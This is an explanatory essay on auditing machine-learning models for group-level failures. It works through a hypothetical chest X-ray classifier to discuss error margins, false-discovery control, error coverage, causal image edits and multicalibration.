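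A rule that describes where a model fails must not refer to the model's mistakes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They avoid this by considering only groups that a reasonably simple rule can define from people's attributes.

### Worse performance on the complete group

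The auditors have to count all 400 undrained collapsed lungs, including the 240 that the model detected, because a slice picked out for its errors can make a harmless group look weak. The margin of error for a rate p measured on n images is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

which here is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.05. The true miss rate is therefore probably between 35% and 45%.

Whether 40% is bad depends on the comparison. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, define the disparity of a group G as

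ε(G) = average of L over G − θ,

where L is any measure of performance and θ is a target the auditor chooses. With L as the error rate and θ as the 6% for all images, the disparity is 34 points. But most of those images are of people without a collapsed lung, on whom the model can only raise false alarms. Comparing like with like means using the miss rate for all collapsed lungs, which is 19% and gives a disparity of 21 points, or the 5% for those with a drain, which gives 35. A hospital might prefer a fixed clinical standard. An account that reports a gap without naming the comparison is hard to interpret.

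### Fresh data and the number of groups searched

Suppose the auditors suspected no particular group and searched 1,000 groups, none of which the model handles worse than the rest. At the usual 5% level, about 50 would still look significant. Testing those 50 again on fresh data would leave two or three false alarms.

The higher miss rate in the undrained group would easily pass a stricter test. If the group's true miss rate were 19%, the same as for all collapsed lungs, the model would miss about 76 of the 400, give or take 8, but it missed 160.

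Slice Finder limits false discoveries as it searches a table. A common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of all m groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k groups. When the tests are independent, the share of flags that are false should average at most q, a limit the auditor chooses. With 1,000 groups and q set to 10%, an auditor could flag 20 groups if the twentieth p-value were at most 0.002, and would expect no more than about two of those flags to be false.

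Cherian and Candès apply this kind of control to COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age in the records of 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%.

Cherian and Candès use a stricter method to certify that a model does well enough on a group, because wrongly clearing a model is usually worse than wrongly flagging it. They resample the test data with replacement many times, each time recording the largest deviation, over all the groups, between a group's figure in the resampled data and its figure in the original. After rescaling to keep the smallest groups from dominating, the 95th percentile of these deviations gives a margin that holds for every group at once. An auditor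 can then pick out the worst-looking group and still rely on its bound. In an artificial example, a model's prediction ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. With 4,000 data points and 1,275 intervals of the input to check, they could say with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace repeated resampling with a formula that is several orders of magnitude faster. They also issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data are compatible with no disparity. This is a weak basis for a certificate, because a small test set can be compatible with no disparity even when there is a large one. An upper bound on the size of the disparity is more useful to a hospital.

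### Coverage of the model's failures

The 160 missed cases are 27% of the model's 600 failures. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* calls this share "error coverage", and the company's debugging tool shows it alongside a group's error rate and size. Each figure can mislead without the others. If the model misreads all ten X-rays in a group, the group's error rate is 100%, but it covers under 2% of the failures. The whole dataset, treated as one group, covers every failure but has an error rate of 6%.

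The 27% also overstates how much the missing drain could explain. The model misses 5% of collapsed lungs with a drain, so it would probably have missed about 20 of the 400 even with a drain. The other 140 are 23% of all failures.

When groups of failures overlap, auditors cannot add the groups' coverage together, because that counts the shared failures twice. Suppose a model fails on 600 X-rays, of which 160 show undrained collapsed lungs and 180 come from portable machines. If 100 failures belong to both groups, the two groups together cover 160 + 180 − 100 = 240 failures, which is 40% of the total rather than 57%.

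The number of groups also need not equal the number of faults. One fault may affect several groups. When Chen and colleagues repaired a bear classifier on one error slice, white teddy bears that were sitting, accuracy also rose on other error slices that shared one of those tags. Conversely, a broad group can hide several faults. Among blond men, for example, *CB-SLICE* distinguishes young men from men with rosy cheeks as possible separate weaknesses. Merging them would leave coverage unchanged but might lead a developer to look for one cause where there are two.

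The auditors should report the remaining 440 failures as unexplained and examine a random sample of them. If 30 of 100 sampled failures came from one old machine, their next hypothesis might be that the machine contributes to the failures.

### A shared cause

Patients without a drain may also have smaller collapses, so the missing drain could be a sign of the real cause rather than the cause. InfEmbed groups errors influenced by the same training examples, which is evidence of a shared origin. CB-SLICE can switch a concept on or off, but only in a model built to predict concepts first. The auditors of an ordinary X-ray classifier can edit the images instead.

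Suppose they digitally add a drain to each of the 160 missed cases, and the model now detects 120 of them. The remaining 40, a quarter of the group's failures, need another explanation. Some of these collapses may be too small for the model to detect, and some labels may be wrong.

Even the 120 corrections are not conclusive. If a drain raises the model's score on every X-ray, adding one could correct a case that the model had missed because the collapse was tiny. Removing the drains from the 600 drained cases would test more directly why the two groups' miss rates differ. If the model then missed 210 of them, its miss rate would have risen from 5% to 35%, and the drain would account for 30 of the 35 percentage points between the groups' miss rates. If the rate hardly changed, some other difference, such as the size of the collapse, would have to explain most of the gap.

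Both edits need controls. The auditors could draw a heart-monitor wire instead of a drain, or redraw a patch of the image without adding anything. If the wire corrects as many cases as the drain does, the model responds to bright lines in general. If redrawing the patch also corrects as many, the model is probably responding to traces of the editing.

Editing software can also reproduce the correlation that the auditors want to test. For *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on 487,680 chest X-rays, in which drains and collapsed lungs often occur together. When they used an earlier editing method to remove a collapsed lung from an image, the generator removed the drain as well. Their method uses two masks, one for the region that should change and one for the region that must stay the same. It still cannot guarantee that nothing else changes,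 and someone has to supply the masks.

### Correct predictions of new failures

An explanation can fit every known failure and still be wrong about the next one, so the auditors should write down their predictions before looking at new results. If a second hospital has 250 undrained collapsed lungs, the first audit implies that the model will miss about 100. Allowing for chance in both samples, any number from about 81 to 119 would be consistent with the first audit. If the model missed only 40, the explanation would have left out something that differs between the hospitals, such as how early patients get an X-ray.

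Predicting a different kind of failure is a harder test. A model that treats drains as a sign of a collapsed lung should raise false alarms on patients who still have a drain after the lung has recovered. Suppose 100 of the 9,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung show a drain, and the model wrongly flags 70 of them. The rival explanation, that undrained collapses are smaller and harder to see, gives no reason to expect these false alarms. Reliance on drains might now account for as many as 230 of the 600 failures, or 38%.

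Pérez-García and colleagues tested this prediction on real X-rays. Their test set had only 16 images with a drain but no collapsed lung, so they made 628 more by editing out the collapsed lung and keeping the drain. A classifier trained on the same collection was right on 93.3% of the ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones.

Poor editing might have caused the first classifier's drop, for example by leaving part of the collapse visible. To check, the team trained a second classifier on a different collection to outline collapsed lungs and drains as well as detect the disease. It scored 93.7% on the ordinary images and 81.7% on the edited ones, so poor editing does not explain most of the first classifier's drop. The second classifier's smaller drop could come from imperfect edits or, as the team believes, from a weaker reliance on drains.

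### Guarantees for a whole family of groups

An audit like this one tests a single suspected group. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are stronger because each limits a model's bias on every group in a chosen family. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) developed multicalibration, and *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) built an auditing method around multiaccuracy, the weaker condition.

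Let f(x) be the probability that the model predicts for input x, and y(x) the correct label, 0 or 1. Let C be a family of functions, each of which gives every input a value between −1 and 1. The model is multiaccurate for C, with tolerance α, if

average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α for every function c in C.

To check a group, the auditor uses a function that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. The family also includes the negative of this function, so bias in either direction counts. The average then equals the group's share of the data multiplied by the average bias inside the group.

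Limiting bias in a small group therefore requires a small tolerance α. If the hospital's classifier outputs only 0 or 1, its average bias on undrained collapsed lungs is −0.40, because it misses 40% of them. These cases are 4% of the data, so multiplying the bias by the group's share gives −0.016, and the model would pass with α at 0.02. Limiting the bias to 0.1 in a group this size requires an α of 0.004.

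Opposite errors can also cancel in an average. Of the 9,300 X-rays without a drain, 400 show a collapsed lung. The model flags 580, of which 240 are correct and 340 are false alarms. Its average bias on these X-rays is (580 − 400) ÷ 9,300, or about +0.02. By this measure, the model flags slightly too many patients without a drain, but it also misses 40% of those with a collapsed lung.

Multicalibration prevents this cancellation by separating inputs by score. In every group in the family, among inputs the model gives a probability v, the share with the condition must be within α of v. The hospital's classifier fails this test badly, since only 41% of the undrained X-rays it scores as 1 show a collapsed lung.

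The stronger condition takes more data and computation. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, study a compromise that requires multiaccuracy for every group but calibration only over the whole population. They prove that with multiaccuracy alone, a rule in the family can have a correlation of 0.5 with the labels even when no way of converting the model's predictions into answers gives any correlation. Once the model is also calibrated overall, rounding its predictions to yes or no gives answers that correlate with the labels at least as well as the best rule in the family.

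### Auditing as a learning problem

A family can contain too many groups to check one by one, since twenty yes-or-no attributes can define about a million groups. Checking each attribute separately can miss failures on their combinations. Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population split evenly and independently by race and gender. It accepts half the people of each race and half the people of each gender, but no black women.

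The amount of data is not the main obstacle, because the number of examples needed grows with the number of attributes rather than the number of groups. The difficulty is finding the badly treated group among so many. Kim and colleagues approach this by training a second model, the auditor, to predict the first model's residual, f(x) − y(x). If h is the function that the auditor learns, the first model fails the audit when

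average of h(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) > α.

An average well above zero on fresh data means that the errors follow a pattern which h has picked up.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this connection also holds in the other direction. For the two fairness measures they study, searching a family for an unfairly treated group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance whenever the family contains a good one. This task is intractable in the worst case, even for rules that only join attributes with "and". But ordinary learning methods often succeed at it on real data, and when they do, the audit succeeds too.

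Kim and colleagues tested their auditor on a network that classified the gender of faces. They used 855 labelled images for the audit, with no information about race or skin colour, and corrected the network's predictions wherever the auditor found a pattern. On 415 other images, the error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%. The auditor also helped with diagnosis, because the size of h(x) indicates how wrong the network is likely to be on a new image. In the first round, the images with the largest h(x) were of women, both black and white. After one correction, they were all of dark-skinned women.

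The corrections lowered the error rate for women from 23.1% to 11.3% on a second, larger collection, but raised the rate for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. The method's "do no harm" theorem allows a group's error rate to triple and then rise by a further margin.

The guarantee does not cover groups outside the family. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that experiments with one leading multicalibration method used at most three attributes, which gave roughly 14 to 28 groups. If the hospital's records list age, sex and ward but not drains, a family built from those records has no group for undrained patients, and the model could pass while missing 40% of their collapsed lungs. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that practitioners often struggle to specify groups by hand, and consider this one reason industry was slow to adopt multicalibration. Their algorithm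 is now part of hundreds of models in use at Meta.

Building the family from an embedding removes the need to name the groups, but the embedding must capture the relevant features. Kim and colleagues repeated their test with three representations of the images. The remaining error for dark-skinned women was 12.5% with a network trained to compress and reconstruct faces, and 13.6% and 17.0% with two layers of the classifier itself. The test set had only about 90 such women, so these differences amount to a few faces.

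### Failures with no shared cause

Asking for a shared cause assumes that there is one, but some failures may not have one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecast made a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities. It gives an 80% chance of rain each day in the first city and 20% in the second, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecast could hardly have been better, yet the first city had two sunny days when rain had seemed likely, because nothing known a year earlier distinguished those days from the other eight.

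Some of the hospital's 440 remaining failures may be unavoidable with X-rays alone. If two X-rays look the same and only a more detailed scan shows which patient has a collapsed lung, any classifier that sees only the X-rays will get one of them wrong. Full coverage is therefore not a sensible target, and an account that claims it has probably used very broad groups or fitted its groups to noise.

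The auditors can still look for signs that a pattern remains. They could train a second model to predict the 440 failures and test it on new X-rays. If it did no better than chance, the failures would have no pattern that this kind of model could learn from that much data, though another kind might find one. They could also ask several radiologists to read a sample without seeing the labels. If the radiologists disagreed with each other, the images might not contain enough information to determine the correct label.

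### Groups that do not match the model

People look for groups they can name, but training doesn't require a network to divide its inputs into the same groups. The hospital's classifier may respond to any bright line across the upper lung. It would then do well on some patients without a drain who have a monitor wire there, and badly on some patients whose drain looks faint. "No drain" would only roughly describe where the classifier fails. A developer who collected more X-rays without drains might leave its reliance on wires unchanged.

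*Clustered Calibration* (2025) starts from this mismatch. Multicalibration depends on groups that someone has identified beforehand, so it may overlook others that the model has implicitly learned. The paper's method looks for these groups in the model's representation of the data.

This objection matters more for some uses of a diagnosis than for others. A hospital that wants to send doubtful X-rays to a radiologist needs only a score that predicts errors on new images, not a name for the group. A regulator or a second hospital needs a description, but an approximate one can serve if the auditors report how well it fits. The wire and drain edits would help the auditors choose one. If adding a wire corrected 90 of the 160 missed cases and adding a drain corrected 120, "no bright line across the lung" would probably be a better description than "no drain".

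### Inputs that the data lack

A test set can reveal failures only on the kinds of input it contains. Kim and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the important groups are well represented in the audit data. If the hospital's 10,000 X-rays include no children, every figure in its audit could be correct without measuring how well the model detects a collapsed lung in a child.

For models that take text as input, researchers can generate the missing cases. *FailureAtlas* (2025) searches for failures of text-to-image models by building prompts from objects and attributes, starting with simple combinations and moving to more complex ones. It explored 439,467 combinations for one version of Stable Diffusion and counted 247,430 of them as error slices. Some were as simple as the single word "screwdriver", for which the model often failed to draw a recognisable object. As with the bear slices, many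 of these combinations probably share a cause.

Medical images are harder to generate convincingly. RadEdit could add fluid or a pacemaker to a healthy X-ray, but it could not test how well a program outlines the lungs when the heart is enlarged, because the edit would move the edge of the lung and the original reference outline would no longer be correct. Someone also had to suspect each weakness before the team could create images to test for it. The hospital would do better to collect real X-rays of children, and it should limit its conclusions to adults until it has them.
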